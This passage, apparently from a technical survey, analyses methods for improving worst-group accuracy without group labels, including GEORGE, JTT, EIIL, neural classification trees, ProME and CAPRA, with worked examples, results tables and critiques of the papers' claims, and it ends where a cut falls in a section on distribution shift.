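The strong penalty made standard training much worse on the rare birds, and the toy example by Sohoni and colleagues shows how this can happen. Its common positives lie around (4, 4) and its rare ones around (−4, 2), and the negatives mirror them. If the rare positives make up a share $\alpha$ of their class, and the clouds are narrow enough to treat as points, the average loss of a linear classifier with weights $(w_1, w_2)$ is

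$$(1-\alpha)\log\big(1 + e^{-(4w_1 + 4w_2)}\big) + \alpha \log\big(1 + e^{-(-4w_1 + 2w_2)}\big).$$

Sohoni and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector, and we set the cap at 1 here. Equal weights, (0.71, 0.71), give a loss of 0.003 on the common cloud and 1.63 on the rare one. The robust weights, (−0.24, 0.97), give 0.053 on both. Group DRO minimizes the larger of the two losses, so the robust weights are better under it whatever the value of $\alpha$. Standard training minimizes the average loss, in which the rare cloud counts only in proportion to $\alpha$. The robust weights always average 0.053. Equal weights average 0.166 when 10% of the positives are rare, which is worse, but 0.005 when 0.1% are rare, which is far below 0.053.

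The best weights for standard training change gradually between these cases. At a share of about 0.4%, the decision boundary passes through the middle of the rare cloud, and below that the classifier gets most of the rare examples wrong. As the share approaches zero, standard training's accuracy on the rare examples also approaches zero, while group DRO's approaches 100%.

The cap on weight length matters as much as the rarity. Doubling it to 2 moves the tipping point from 0.4% to about 0.002%, because longer weights make the loss on the common cloud negligible, so the classifier can fit the rare one. The example therefore models a heavily penalised network well, but it is a poor model of a network that fits all its training data and fails on the rare group only at test time.

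### GEORGE step by step

GEORGE (Sohoni et al.) applies group DRO to data without group labels. It first trains an ordinary network on the class labels and extracts the network's embedding of each training example.

GEORGE next reduces the embeddings to fewer dimensions. For skin lesions (ISIC) and handwritten digits, it used two coordinates from UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points close together. For Waterbirds and CelebA, it used a single number, the example's position along the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. This number mostly reflects how wrong or nearly wrong the network was, so clustering it is close to inferring groups from mistakes.

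GEORGE then clusters each class separately with a Gaussian mixture. It tries every number of clusters from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the best average silhouette score. For a single point, the score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. A point with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ scores 0.75, and one with $a = 3$ and $b = 4$ scores 0.25.

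Sohoni and colleagues noticed that this often missed small clusters even when they were well separated, and small clusters are often the rare subclasses that matter. GEORGE therefore splits each cluster into five and keeps a piece as a new cluster if it has at least a minimum number of points and a higher silhouette score than those points had before the split. It skips this step when each embedding is a single number, as in the Waterbirds and CelebA experiments, so those results don't test it.

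Finally, GEORGE trains a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups. It saves the version with the best accuracy on the worst validation cluster. The procedure takes two to three times as long as standard training. On Waterbirds and CelebA, shortening the second stage reduced this to 1.3 times as long and kept over 70% of the improvement.

The silhouette score is the weakest part of this automation. On CelebA, retraining worked far better with clusters of embeddings from BiT, the network pretrained on a large image collection, than with clusters of the model's own features. But the BiT clusters had lower silhouette scores, so the automatic rule would have rejected them.

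### What the theorem assumes

Sohoni and colleagues prove that GEORGE can approach the lowest achievable worst-subclass loss at the same rate as group DRO with the true labels. With $n$ examples, the excess loss shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The theorem gets its good clusters by assumption. Each subclass must follow its own distinct Gaussian distribution, in a feature space that the algorithm can access, and the algorithm must receive the correct number of subclasses. Each example then counts towards every subclass $c$ of its class $y$ with the weight

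$$w(x, c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid y)},$$

so an ambiguous example contributes to several subclasses. In the experiments, the features need not be Gaussian, the silhouette score picks the number of clusters, and each example belongs to one cluster only.

A supporting lemma shows how accurate the estimated distributions have to be. Suppose they differ from the true ones by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If no loss exceeds $M$ and the smallest estimated subclass has a share $\pi$ of the data, the error in a subclass's estimated loss is at most

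$$\frac{3M\varepsilon}{\pi}$$

plus a term that vanishes with more data. For a subclass with a 1% share, keeping this bound below a tenth of $M$ requires $\varepsilon$ to be at most 0.03%. The bound is a worst case, and much cruder clusters can still help, but it gives little assurance about rare subclasses.

### Results by dataset

The digit task, U-MNIST, is to tell digits below five from the rest, with 95% of the eights removed. The table gives performance on the worst subclass. For ISIC, it gives AUC under two definitions of the hard subclass: benign lesions without a coloured patch, and benign lesions that needed a biopsy.

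| Dataset | Standard training | GEORGE | Group DRO, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.3% | 76.2% | 90.7% |
| U-MNIST | 93.9% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| CelebA | 40.3% | 53.7% | 89.3% |
| ISIC, biopsy | 0.875 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| ISIC, no patch | 0.922 | 0.912 | 0.923 |

Sohoni and colleagues summarise this as a 22% average reduction in worst-subclass error, compared with 51% for group DRO with true labels. These are relative reductions, so the drop from 36.7% to 23.8% on Waterbirds counts as 35%. The average covers four datasets and uses the biopsy definition for ISIC. GEORGE's average would be about 19% with the no-patch definition, where it did slightly worse than standard training.

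The paper's abstract also reports an improvement of "up to 22 percentage points", but this figure comes from Waterbirds alone, where worst-group accuracy rose from 60.7% to 83.3% when the validation data contained more of the rare groups than the training data did. With validation data that matched the training data, the gain was 13 points.

On ISIC, clustering found the hard subclasses quite well, but even retraining with the true subclass labels didn't help, probably because those lesions are inherently hard to classify. GEORGE still lowered the overall AUC from 0.957 to 0.927. Someone who retrains without group labels could lower the overall AUC in the same way and never learn that even the true labels wouldn't have helped.

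On CelebA, clustering gained 13 points, but two simpler baselines did better. One ran group DRO with only the hair-colour classes as groups, and the other used random groups inside each class. These clusters therefore added nothing, and the gain over standard training must have come from other parts of the procedure, such as the stronger weight penalty or the equal emphasis on both classes. With clusters of BiT embeddings instead, worst-group accuracy on CelebA reached 87.3%, close to the result with true labels. On the other three datasets, BiT did worse than the model's own features, and on the digits it never produced a separate cluster for the eights.

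GEORGE does best when the spurious feature dominates the embedding. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists results on coloured digits, where colour matches the class in 99.5% of the training images. In the worst group, standard training gets every example wrong, while GEORGE gets 76.4% right and group DRO with true group labels gets 78.5%. The paper also compares ExMap, which clusters maps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. Without any group labels, ExMap reached 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, well above GEORGE. The figures for both methods come from their original papers, so differences in training may account for some of the gap.

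### When a cluster mixes two subgroups

Suppose cluster A has 20 examples from a failing subgroup, with an average loss of 1.5, and 80 easy ones with a loss of 0.1. Its average loss is

$$0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.38.$$

Cluster B has a loss of 0.5 throughout. Group DRO shifts weight from A to B, which takes weight away from the examples with a loss of 1.5. Even if A had the higher loss, four-fifths of any extra weight on it would go to examples that don't need it.

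On CelebA, the standard model correctly classified 56.7% of its worst cluster but only 40.3% of blond men. After retraining with GEORGE, the figures were 70.8% and 53.7%, so accuracy on the worst cluster overestimated worst-group accuracy by 17 points.

Impure clusters can still help if the rare group makes up a larger share of them than of the class as a whole. We can estimate the effect from the precision and recall that Sohoni and colleagues report if we assume that training gives the relevant cluster half of its class's total weight.

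| Rare group | Share of its class | Precision of the cluster | Share of the class's weight after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds on land | 5% | 19% | 10% |
| Blond men, model's own features | 6% | 14% | 8% |
| Blond men, BiT embeddings | 6% | 93% | 48% |

The weight on waterbirds pictured on land doubles, but the weight on blond men hardly changes until BiT produces a purer cluster. This fits the retraining results and explains how a cluster that is 81% wrong can be useful.

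### When a tiny cluster takes over

A cluster can also be too small. Suppose clustering isolates five photographs with wrong labels, whose average loss is 3, while a genuine rare group of 100 has a loss of 1. With $\eta = 0.01$, after 200 draws from each group, the ratio of their weights is

$$e^{0.01 \times 200 \times (3 - 1)} = e^4 \approx 55,$$

if the losses haven't changed in the meantime. The five photographs now have 98% of the weight that the two groups share, and each of them counts about 1,100 times as much as a member of the genuine group. The model learns wrong labels at the expense of the birds that needed help.

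The correction for small groups makes this worse. With $C = 2$, the value GEORGE used on Waterbirds, it adds 0.89 to the loss of the five photographs and 0.2 to that of the hundred. The correction helps when the groups are real, but it also raises the loss of a spurious cluster just because the cluster is tiny, which is why GEORGE's minimum cluster size is so important.

Sohoni and colleagues measured the effect of fragmentation on U-MNIST by fixing the number of clusters per class. Worst-subclass accuracy was 95.0% with 2 clusters, 96.3% with 5, 95.9% with 10, 94.4% with 25 and 90.8% with 100, which is 3 points below standard training. They also deliberately mislabelled some training examples. GEORGE, modified to discard small clusters, still beat standard training on U-MNIST and ISIC as long as each class had fewer wrong labels than its smallest subclass had members. They didn't try this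 on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the smallest subclasses make up only about 1% of the training data. When labelling errors outnumber the members of a rare subclass, the losses alone can't distinguish the two.

High loss can be a poor guide even when the labels are right. *HERMES* (2026) compares ways of mixing text for training language models, including DoReMi, which uses group DRO to decide how much of each kind of text to include. DoReMi did worse than uniform proportions, and the gap was largest when k-means formed the groups. This may be because the worst-group objective favoured clusters such as garbled scanned text and code templates, which have high loss but teach the model little that the evaluation measured. The study doesn't test this explanation.

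### Appearance-based cohorts in medical images

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, ask whether clusters can replace demographic labels when the aim is equal performance across patients. Combining sex with several age bands quickly leaves too few patients per group, whereas an algorithm can keep the number of clusters small. Their method fits a Gaussian mixture to image embeddings and chooses the number of clusters by the Bayesian information criterion, which charges each extra cluster for the parameters it adds. It then minimises

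$$\text{average loss} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness},$$

where the unfairness term can be the loss of the worst cluster or the gap between the worst and the best.

They trained six existing robustness or fairness methods twice, once with demographic labels and once with clusters, on two collections of skin images and one of mammograms. They then measured AUC by recorded sex, age and skin type. Five of the six methods had a higher AUC for the worst demographic group when trained with clusters. For FairDi, the best method, that AUC rose from 0.851 to 0.869, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from 0.082 to 0.067. For FaMI, the gap widened from 0.095 to 0.106. Five of the seven demographic groupings behind these averages come from one dataset, HAM10000, so the evidence is narrower than the number of datasets suggests.

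Masroor and colleagues give a short proof of why this should work. If every demographic group consists of whole clusters, a group's loss is an average of cluster losses and can't exceed the worst of them. But the clusters line up only weakly with demographics, so this condition doesn't hold, and the improvement is an empirical finding that the proof doesn't guarantee. For example, one of the seven clusters on HAM10000 is 49% male and 51% female, and a model could fail on all its women while the cluster's average loss stayed moderate.

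The clusters differ mainly in their share of malignant lesions, which ranges from 0% to 66%. Masroor and colleagues report higher Brier scores in the clusters with more cancer and interpret this as lower reliability on severe cases. Most of the pattern follows from the cancer rate alone. If a model assigned every patient in a cluster that cluster's cancer rate, $p$, its Brier score would be $p(1-p)$. For the cluster with 36% malignant lesions that is 0.231, and the actual model scored 0.226. For the cluster with 2.6%, the figures are 0.026 and 0.024. AUC is more informative here, and it was lowest, at about 0.61, in clusters with 36% and 19% malignant lesions.

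### Groups tied to named attributes

CAPRA, the method introduced in *Beyond Metadata*, gives up on free clustering. It starts from attributes that an auditor would want to check, such as age band, camera or image quality, and trains networks to estimate them from the image. A small set of images with recorded attributes then corrects the estimates. For each image, the corrected probabilities of an attribute's possible values are

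$$q = (1 - \lambda)\,\text{softmax}(s/\tau) + \lambda\, C.$$

The first term contains the network's scores $s$, softened by a temperature $\tau$ to reduce overconfidence. The second term, $C$, is the fraction of labelled images with the same predicted value that had each true value. If the network is 90% sure that an image is of poor quality, but only 60% of its poor-quality predictions on the labelled set were right, then $\lambda = 0.5$ gives a combined probability of 75%.

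CAPRA weights each attribute by the reliability of its estimates times the accuracy gap across its values, so an attribute has little influence if it can barely be inferred from the image or makes no difference to accuracy. On BRSET, a set of retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease, image quality was the most reliable attribute, but age had the largest gap and received the most weight. CAPRA achieved most of its benefit on BRSET with attributes recorded for 5% of the data.

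The developers added CAPRA to five robust training methods on three datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and average accuracy over the classes rose in 11. The table shows worst-group accuracy for three of the methods. DPE combines several classifiers, and DFR retrains only the last layer on balanced data.

| Method | BRSET | HAM10000 | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO on inferred groups | 51.5% | 20.5% | 48.1% |
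| with CAPRA | 69.9% | 33.2% | 61.4% |
| DPE | 66.9% | 39.1% | 69.6% |
| with CAPRA | 79.0% | 49.4% | 71.5% |
| DFR | 65.7% | 26.8% | 77.7% |
| with CAPRA | 70.4% | 28.0% | 74.5% |

The only decline was for DFR on CheXpert, where DFR without CAPRA was the best method. The large gains for group DRO are hard to interpret. On HAM10000, adding CAPRA raised group DRO's average accuracy over the seven classes from 33.8% to 72.9%. Better groups alone would be unlikely to have such a large effect, which suggests that the original version had trained badly.

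CAPRA's groups matched the recorded attributes much better than ExMap's clusters did on BRSET (83% agreement versus 37%) and HAM10000 (82% versus 28%), but not on CheXpert (71% versus 84%). We would expect CAPRA to have some advantage, since it learns from a sample of those same attributes. Because it relies on a list of named attributes, it also can't find a subgroup defined by something missing from that list.

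The developers ran one test on data from a different source, the handheld-camera photographs of mBRSET, which they did not use for calibration or model selection. The full method did slightly worse than a simpler version of CAPRA on BRSET's worst group (71.1% against 72.9%) but better on the handheld photographs, where accuracy averaged over the classes was 69.1% against 66.8%. Both averages have a margin of about 3 points, so the difference between them may be noise. Macro-F1, which also averages over the classes, improved more clearly, at 60.8% against 52.6%. The developers report no worst-group accuracy on the handheld photographs, so the test doesn't show whether the groups that were weakest on BRSET were also the weakest there.

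## Inferring groups from mistakes and choosing a model without group labels

On Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE clustered examples by a single number that mostly reflected how wrong the first network was on each one. Related methods skip the clustering. They train a first model, treat the examples it misclassifies as the minority group, and give those examples more weight or their own outputs in a second round of training.

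### When errors mark the minority

Suppose a spurious attribute, such as the background of a bird photograph, matches the label in a share $\rho$ of the training data. The examples where it doesn't match are the minority. Suppose also that the first model predicts the label from the background alone, apart from random slips in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. It is then wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the majority and $1-\epsilon$ of the minority. Garg and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to derive the minority's share of the errors:

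$$P(\text{minority} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho + (1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

In a set of 1,000 birds with $\rho = 0.95$, 50 break the pattern. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the model misclassifies 49 of those 50 and 19 of the other 950, so 72% of the errors come from a group that makes up 5% of the data. With $\epsilon = 0.10$, it misclassifies 45 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, and the minority's share of the errors falls to 32%. The minority and majority contribute equally many errors when $\epsilon = 1 - \rho$, so a rarer minority makes up most of the errors only if the first model has a smaller $\epsilon$. At $\rho = 0.995$, even $\epsilon = 0.02$ gives the minority only 20% of the errors.

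This is a special case of the earlier formula for a weak subclass's share of the errors, which gave only 17% when the model was right on 60% of the rare subclass. Errors are a much better guide to the minority here because the model gets nearly all of it wrong. Error-based methods therefore need a first model that fails in this way. They usually get one by stopping training early, when a network has typically learned the easiest feature but hasn't yet memorised the exceptions.

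Real first models fit the assumption only roughly. On Waterbirds, Garg and colleagues train theirs for a single pass through the data. Half the test images break the link between bird and background, so a model that fitted the assumption exactly would score 50% on the test set whatever the value of $\epsilon$. The actual model scored 59.9% overall and 18.6% on its worst group, so it already classified some minority birds correctly, and an error-based method would miss such birds. Wrong labels cause the opposite problem. If someone labels a water bird on water as a land bird, a model that follows the background will predict "water bird" and be counted as wrong, so the method will mistake the image for a minority example.

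### Four earlier ways to use the errors

Garg and colleagues summarise several versions of this idea developed between 2021 and 2024. The simplest, JTT ("just train twice"), stops training a standard model early, then trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. JTT uses an extra weight of 50 on Waterbirds, which would raise the minority's share of the total training weight from 5% to 57% if $\epsilon$ were 0.02, but only to 29% if $\epsilon$ were 0.10.

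EIIL looks for the split of the training data on which the first model's behaviour varies most. It treats the resulting parts as environments, meaning data collected under different conditions, and trains a robust model on them. XRM trains two networks on separate halves of the data and uses the confident mistakes each makes on the other's half, which it hasn't memorised. XRM doesn't need a validation set with group labels. GIC infers groups from a classifier that predicts the spurious attribute and whose predictions vary when the distribution shifts.

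All four use the inferred groups or weights in a separate training step and then discard them. The final model outputs only a class.

### Neural classification trees

Garg and colleagues keep the groups in the finished model. Their neural classification tree, from June 2026, starts as an ordinary network with one output per class. After a short first round of training, every training example at node $\ell$ moves to

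$$\ell_{\text{new}} = 2\ell + d,$$

where $d$ is 0 if the network assigned the example to its own node and 1 if it did not. With land birds at node 0 and water birds at node 1, the correctly classified land birds go to leaf 0 and the misclassified ones to leaf 1. The water birds go to leaves 2 and 3 in the same way. The second round trains the network to predict the leaf instead of the class, and a third round can split each leaf again.

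At test time, every leaf produces a score, and the model picks the leaf with the highest one. Leaves 0 and 1 both mean "land bird", but leaf 1 also signals that the image resembles the ones the first model got wrong. A leaf can flag a new image without its true label, which the slicing functions in Eyuboglu and colleagues' definition require.

Several details keep the training stable. Easy leaves get a linear output, and hard leaves get a small network of their own. An extra loss term preserves the earlier outputs while the new ones develop. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 86.1% with this term and 68.5% without it. Because hard leaves contain few examples, the method reweights or resamples the leaves, and it merges any hard leaf with fewer than 20 training examples into its easy neighbour.

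The table gives worst-group accuracy, except for ISIC, where it gives the AUC for benign lesions without a patch. CnC extends JTT by pushing the inferred groups apart in the embedding. The coloured digits are the ones from the previous section.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | U-MNIST | Coloured digits | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.922 |
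| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% | 95.7% | 76.4% | 0.912 |
| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% | 96.7% | – | 0.923 |
| Classification tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% | 93.7% | 72.9% | 0.924 |
| JTT | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% | 92.2% | 74.5% | 0.862 |
| EIIL | Validation | 87.3% | 81.3% | 94.0% | 72.8% | 0.921 |
| CnC | Validation | 88.5% | 88.8% | 92.8% | 77.4% | 0.915 |
| DFR | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% | 97.1% | – | 0.922 |
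| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% | 96.8% | 78.5% | 0.923 |

The tree's best result is on CelebA, where it beats GEORGE by 32 points and comes within about 3 points of group DRO without using any group labels. It does no better than standard training on U-MNIST and trails GEORGE on the coloured digits. Its narrow lead on ISIC is smaller than the variation between training runs, which fits the earlier evidence that those lesions are inherently hard to classify. Most of the other methods' figures for Waterbirds, CelebA and the coloured digits come from earlier papers, so training differences may explain some of the gaps.

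Errors identify fewer minority examples when the first model already classifies the minority well. On U-MNIST, accuracy on the worst subclass was 80.8% after the first round, so many of the rare eights never appeared among the errors.

Garg and colleagues also give an unsound theoretical argument for giving each group its own output. In their example, one feature follows the background, with averages of +2 and −2, and another follows the class, with averages of +1 and −1, both with unit noise. A single linear classifier must ignore the background to minimize the worst group's error, which leaves an error of about 15.9%. Two specialist classifiers, one for birds that match their background and one for birds that don't, would each have an error of 1.3%.

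But each bird has to go to the right specialist, and whether the background matches depends on the label. If matching and non-matching birds are equally common, the background carries no information about the class, so no predictor that sees only these two features can have an average error below 15.9%. Its worst-group error can't be lower than its average, so a tree can't close the gap either, and the support for the method comes from the experiments.

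### What the hard leaves contain

The hard leaves capture most of the known minorities. On Waterbirds, the hard land bird leaf received 82.2% of land birds on water, and the hard water bird leaf received 74.4% of water birds on land. The figures were 73.3% for blond men in CelebA and 71.4% for eights in U-MNIST, but only 47.3% for benign lesions without a patch.

These percentages measure recall, and a leaf with high recall can still contain mostly other examples. After a third round on CelebA, one leaf held 60.3% of the blond men and 14.1% of the blond women. The training data has 1,387 blond men and 22,880 blond women. If the same rates apply to the training data, about four-fifths of the blond people in that leaf are women. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that misrouting a small fraction of a large group can leave the minority outnumbered in a hard leaf.

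An auditor who opened this leaf would therefore see mostly women and might miss the problem with men. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced each output may be more informative. In the five random images shown per leaf, they highlighted the lower face in the easy leaf for blond people and the hair in the hard one.

### ProME: groups from the network in training

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, object to inferring groups with a separate first model, because those groups may not suit the representation that the second model learns. ProME, published in August 2026, takes its groups from the network it is training. After a few rounds of standard training, it averages the embeddings of each class and scales the average to length 1, which gives a prototype $\mu_c$. The margin of an example with embedding $\phi(x)$ and label $y$ is

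$$s(x) = \cos(\phi(x), \mu_y) - \cos(\phi(x), \mu_{\text{other}}).$$

A land bird on water with a similarity of 0.4 to the land bird prototype and 0.6 to the water bird prototype has a margin of −0.2. ProME puts the half of the training data with the lowest margins into one environment and the rest into another. It then continues training with penalties for behaving differently in the two environments, including a penalty on the variance of their average losses.

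A median split is much less selective than an error set. If 5% of the examples break the spurious link, they can make up at most 10% of the low-margin half, even if that half contains all of them. Wang and colleagues report that such examples made up 68% of the low-margin environment on Waterbirds. That is impossible for the training data, so the figure probably describes the test images, where these examples are far more common. The advantage of a median split is that it misses few minority examples.

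ProME trains the network without group labels but needs them for its second stage. In that stage, it freezes several saved versions of the network and fits a new last layer to each, as DFR does. It fits these layers on validation data with group labels and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the same data.

ProME reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. Its average was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for GSR, the best earlier method with the same access to labels. Most of the lead comes from CivilComments, where ProME was 7 points ahead of GSR, while the difference on Waterbirds was 0.2 points.

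The experiments suggest that the inferred groups contribute little to the results. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for four versions of the first stage, before and after fitting the new last layer.

| Version of the first stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by margin in a separate, frozen network | 69.0% | 90.6% |
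| Split by margin, no penalty for differences | 73.0% | 90.7% |

Taking the margins from the network in training gave a 10-point improvement before the new layer was fitted, but no improvement afterwards. The remaining differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Most of the improvement came from the labelled validation data. When Wang and colleagues fitted the last layer on group-balanced training data instead, accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 73.8%, probably because the smallest training group has only 56 images.

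Their comparison also gives some support to error-based groups. XRM with group DRO averaged 83.1% on the same three datasets without group labels, close to the 83.4% for group DRO with the true labels. The figures were published in separate papers, so they are only roughly comparable.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Every method in this section produces many candidate models, one for each combination of settings and stopping point, and the user has to choose among them. JTT, EIIL and many others train without group labels but use them in the validation set to choose a model, which is impossible when the groups are hidden.

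*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which choosing the model with the highest average validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by over 20%. Its benchmark covers 20 training methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 trained models. In the hardest setting, neither the training nor the validation data has group labels, and the researchers choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class.

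In that setting, JTT averaged 60.1% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, about the same as standard training at 59.9%. On CelebA it reached 48.3%, below standard training at 57.6% and well short of the 81.1% reported in its original paper. LfF, which gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model finds hard, averaged only 52.9%. Methods that just balance the classes did better. Group DRO with classes as its groups averaged 64.5%, and DFR and CRT, which both retrain the last layer on balanced classes, averaged about 66%.

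The validation set probably helped DFR reach 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels. In the official version of that set, the background matches the bird only half the time, so a layer fitted on it gets a far higher proportion of minority examples than it would from source data.

The gains also depended on the type of problem. Balancing the last layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with rare classes. It made no difference on datasets where an attribute was merely rare, and accuracy fell by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes absent from the training data.

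Yang and colleagues then compared rules for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with a choice based on the true groups. The averages cover six datasets, three of which also have their own results in the table.

| Rule for choosing the model | Average loss | CelebA | CheXpert | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on the worst class | 1.8 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
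| Highest accuracy averaged over classes | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Smallest accuracy gap between classes | 2.7 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Highest F1 on the worst class | 5.1 | 13.4 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Highest overall AUC | 8.4 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 15.0 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

CelebA's proportions help explain why class accuracy works so much better than overall accuracy. Blond men make up about 0.9% of the training images but 6% of the blond class. If accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only about 0.3 points, while accuracy on the blond class drops by 2.3 points. By the same reasoning, the worst-class rule will fail when the weak group is a tiny part of a large class, or belongs to a class that isn't the worst one. The losses also varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points on CelebA for the worst-class rule.

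Another option is to use inferred groups, as GEORGE does with its clusters. Garg and colleagues group the validation examples by the second-round leaf that the tree predicts for them and take the lowest accuracy of any leaf. They deepen the tree only if this lowest accuracy does not fall clearly below its previous best. Over the course of training, the rank correlation between this measure and true worst-group accuracy was 0.87 on Waterbirds, 0.92 on CelebA and 0.43 on U-MNIST. Accuracy within a leaf is a kind of precision, because the predicted leaf fixes the predicted class. The high correlations are therefore a little surprising, since Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower precision on their worst class.

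That trade-off matters for the final choice too. A diagnostic model chosen only for its worst-group accuracy may raise many more false alarms.

Worst-class accuracy is a sensible default for an auditor with no group labels. If the auditor can pay for some labeling, though, group labels for a few hundred validation examples would probably help more than a more sophisticated way to infer groups in the training data.

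### Two explanations of the same data

Better algorithms cannot entirely remove the need for outside knowledge. In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove this for methods that look for invariant features, whose relationship to the label stays the same in every environment. In their example, each image shows a digit with one of two shapes in one of two colours, and has one of two labels. Half the images come from each of two environments, with no record of which image came from which.

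Two processes could have produced the data. In one, shape determines the label, with some noise, and colour is spurious. In the other, the roles are reversed. The table shows how often each feature matches the label.

| Process | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is invariant | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is invariant | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
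| Colour is invariant | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour is invariant | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Both processes produce identical mixed data. Shape and colour both match the label in 63.75% of the images, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. Any algorithm that receives only images and labels must learn the same thing in both cases, so it will rely on a spurious feature in at least one of them. Lin and colleagues show that such a counterpart exists for mixed data in general.

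The experiment used real digit images, with test data in which the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. IRM, the only method here that received the environment labels, searches for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

| Method | Test accuracy, shape invariant | Test accuracy, colour invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
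| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |

A simple hand calculation reproduces EIIL's failure. Suppose the first model predicts from colour alone, since colour is the better predictor in the mixed data. The model is right on 85% of the images and wrong on 15%. Colour matches the label on every image the model gets right and on none it gets wrong, while shape matches on 75% of the images in both groups. Comparing the groups therefore makes shape look stable and colour look spurious. That conclusion is correct under one process but backwards under the other, where the 15% are ordinary noise rather than a neglected minority.

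Environment labels remove the ambiguity because they show which feature's match rate changes. A weaker kind of information can also be enough. Lin and colleagues use an extra variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the date or the location, and learn a function $\rho(Z)$ that sorts examples into environments. Here $H$ stands for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the listed variables are known. The variable has to meet two conditions:

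$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho.$$

The first condition requires that $Z$ add no information about the label beyond what the invariant features $X_v$ provide. The second requires that the link between each spurious feature $X_s$ and the label change across some split by $Z$. In the digit example with invariant shape, the true environments reduce the uncertainty about the label left by colour by only about 0.014 bits, so detecting the difference in a real dataset might take many examples. An arbitrary assignment of individual examples to environments, as in EIIL, breaks the first condition because the assignment can carry information about the label.

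In a test on CelebA, the method had to recognise smiles when smiling was correlated with gender. Its worst accuracy on the test data was 47.6% with one extra attribute, the same as for standard training, and 67.3% with seven attributes, none of them gender. IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. The type of attribute also matters. When Lin and colleagues predicted land cover in Africa from satellite data collected elsewhere, accuracy was 66.1% when they split the data by location and 62.5% when they split it by climate, probably because climate helps to predict land cover directly. A hospital's name could cause the same problem in chest X-rays if some hospitals treat far more cases of the disease than others.

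Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, look for an assumption that would make the extra variable unnecessary. They prove a similar impossibility result for graph data, such as molecules. They then assume that the invariant and spurious parts don't have equally strong links to the label in any environment, and say that this resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*. As stated, the assumption doesn't seem to resolve it, because colour has the stronger link in both environments under both digit processes. The assumption therefore holds for both processes and cannot separate them. One would also have to know whether the stronger feature is the spurious one. Their method gets this information from an additional model, which has to be sensitive to changes in the environment.

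Error-based methods succeed on benchmarks because the designers have already decided which feature is spurious. In Waterbirds, CelebA and the coloured digits, a standard model learns that feature first, so treating its errors as the minority group is correct. Using group labels in the validation set to choose settings helps further, because it favours settings that suit the designers' decision. With a new dataset, someone still has to decide which feature is spurious. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays may rely on chest drains, and its errors will then include collapsed lungs without a drain. But only someone who knows that doctors insert drains after the diagnosis can tell that the model should not rely on them.

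## Whether discovered slices predict failures under distribution shift

Suppose an audit at one hospital finds that a model misses collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. Another hospital can rely on this finding only if the model fails on the same kind of patients there, which depends on how the two hospitals' data differ.

### What a shift can change

Divide the source data into slices that don't overlap. Slice $c$ makes up a share $p_c$ of the source and $q_c$ of the target, and the model's error rate on it is $e_c$ at the source and $e'_c$ at the target. A share $\nu$ of the target is unlike anything at the source and has the error rate $e_{\text{new}}$. The total error then changes by

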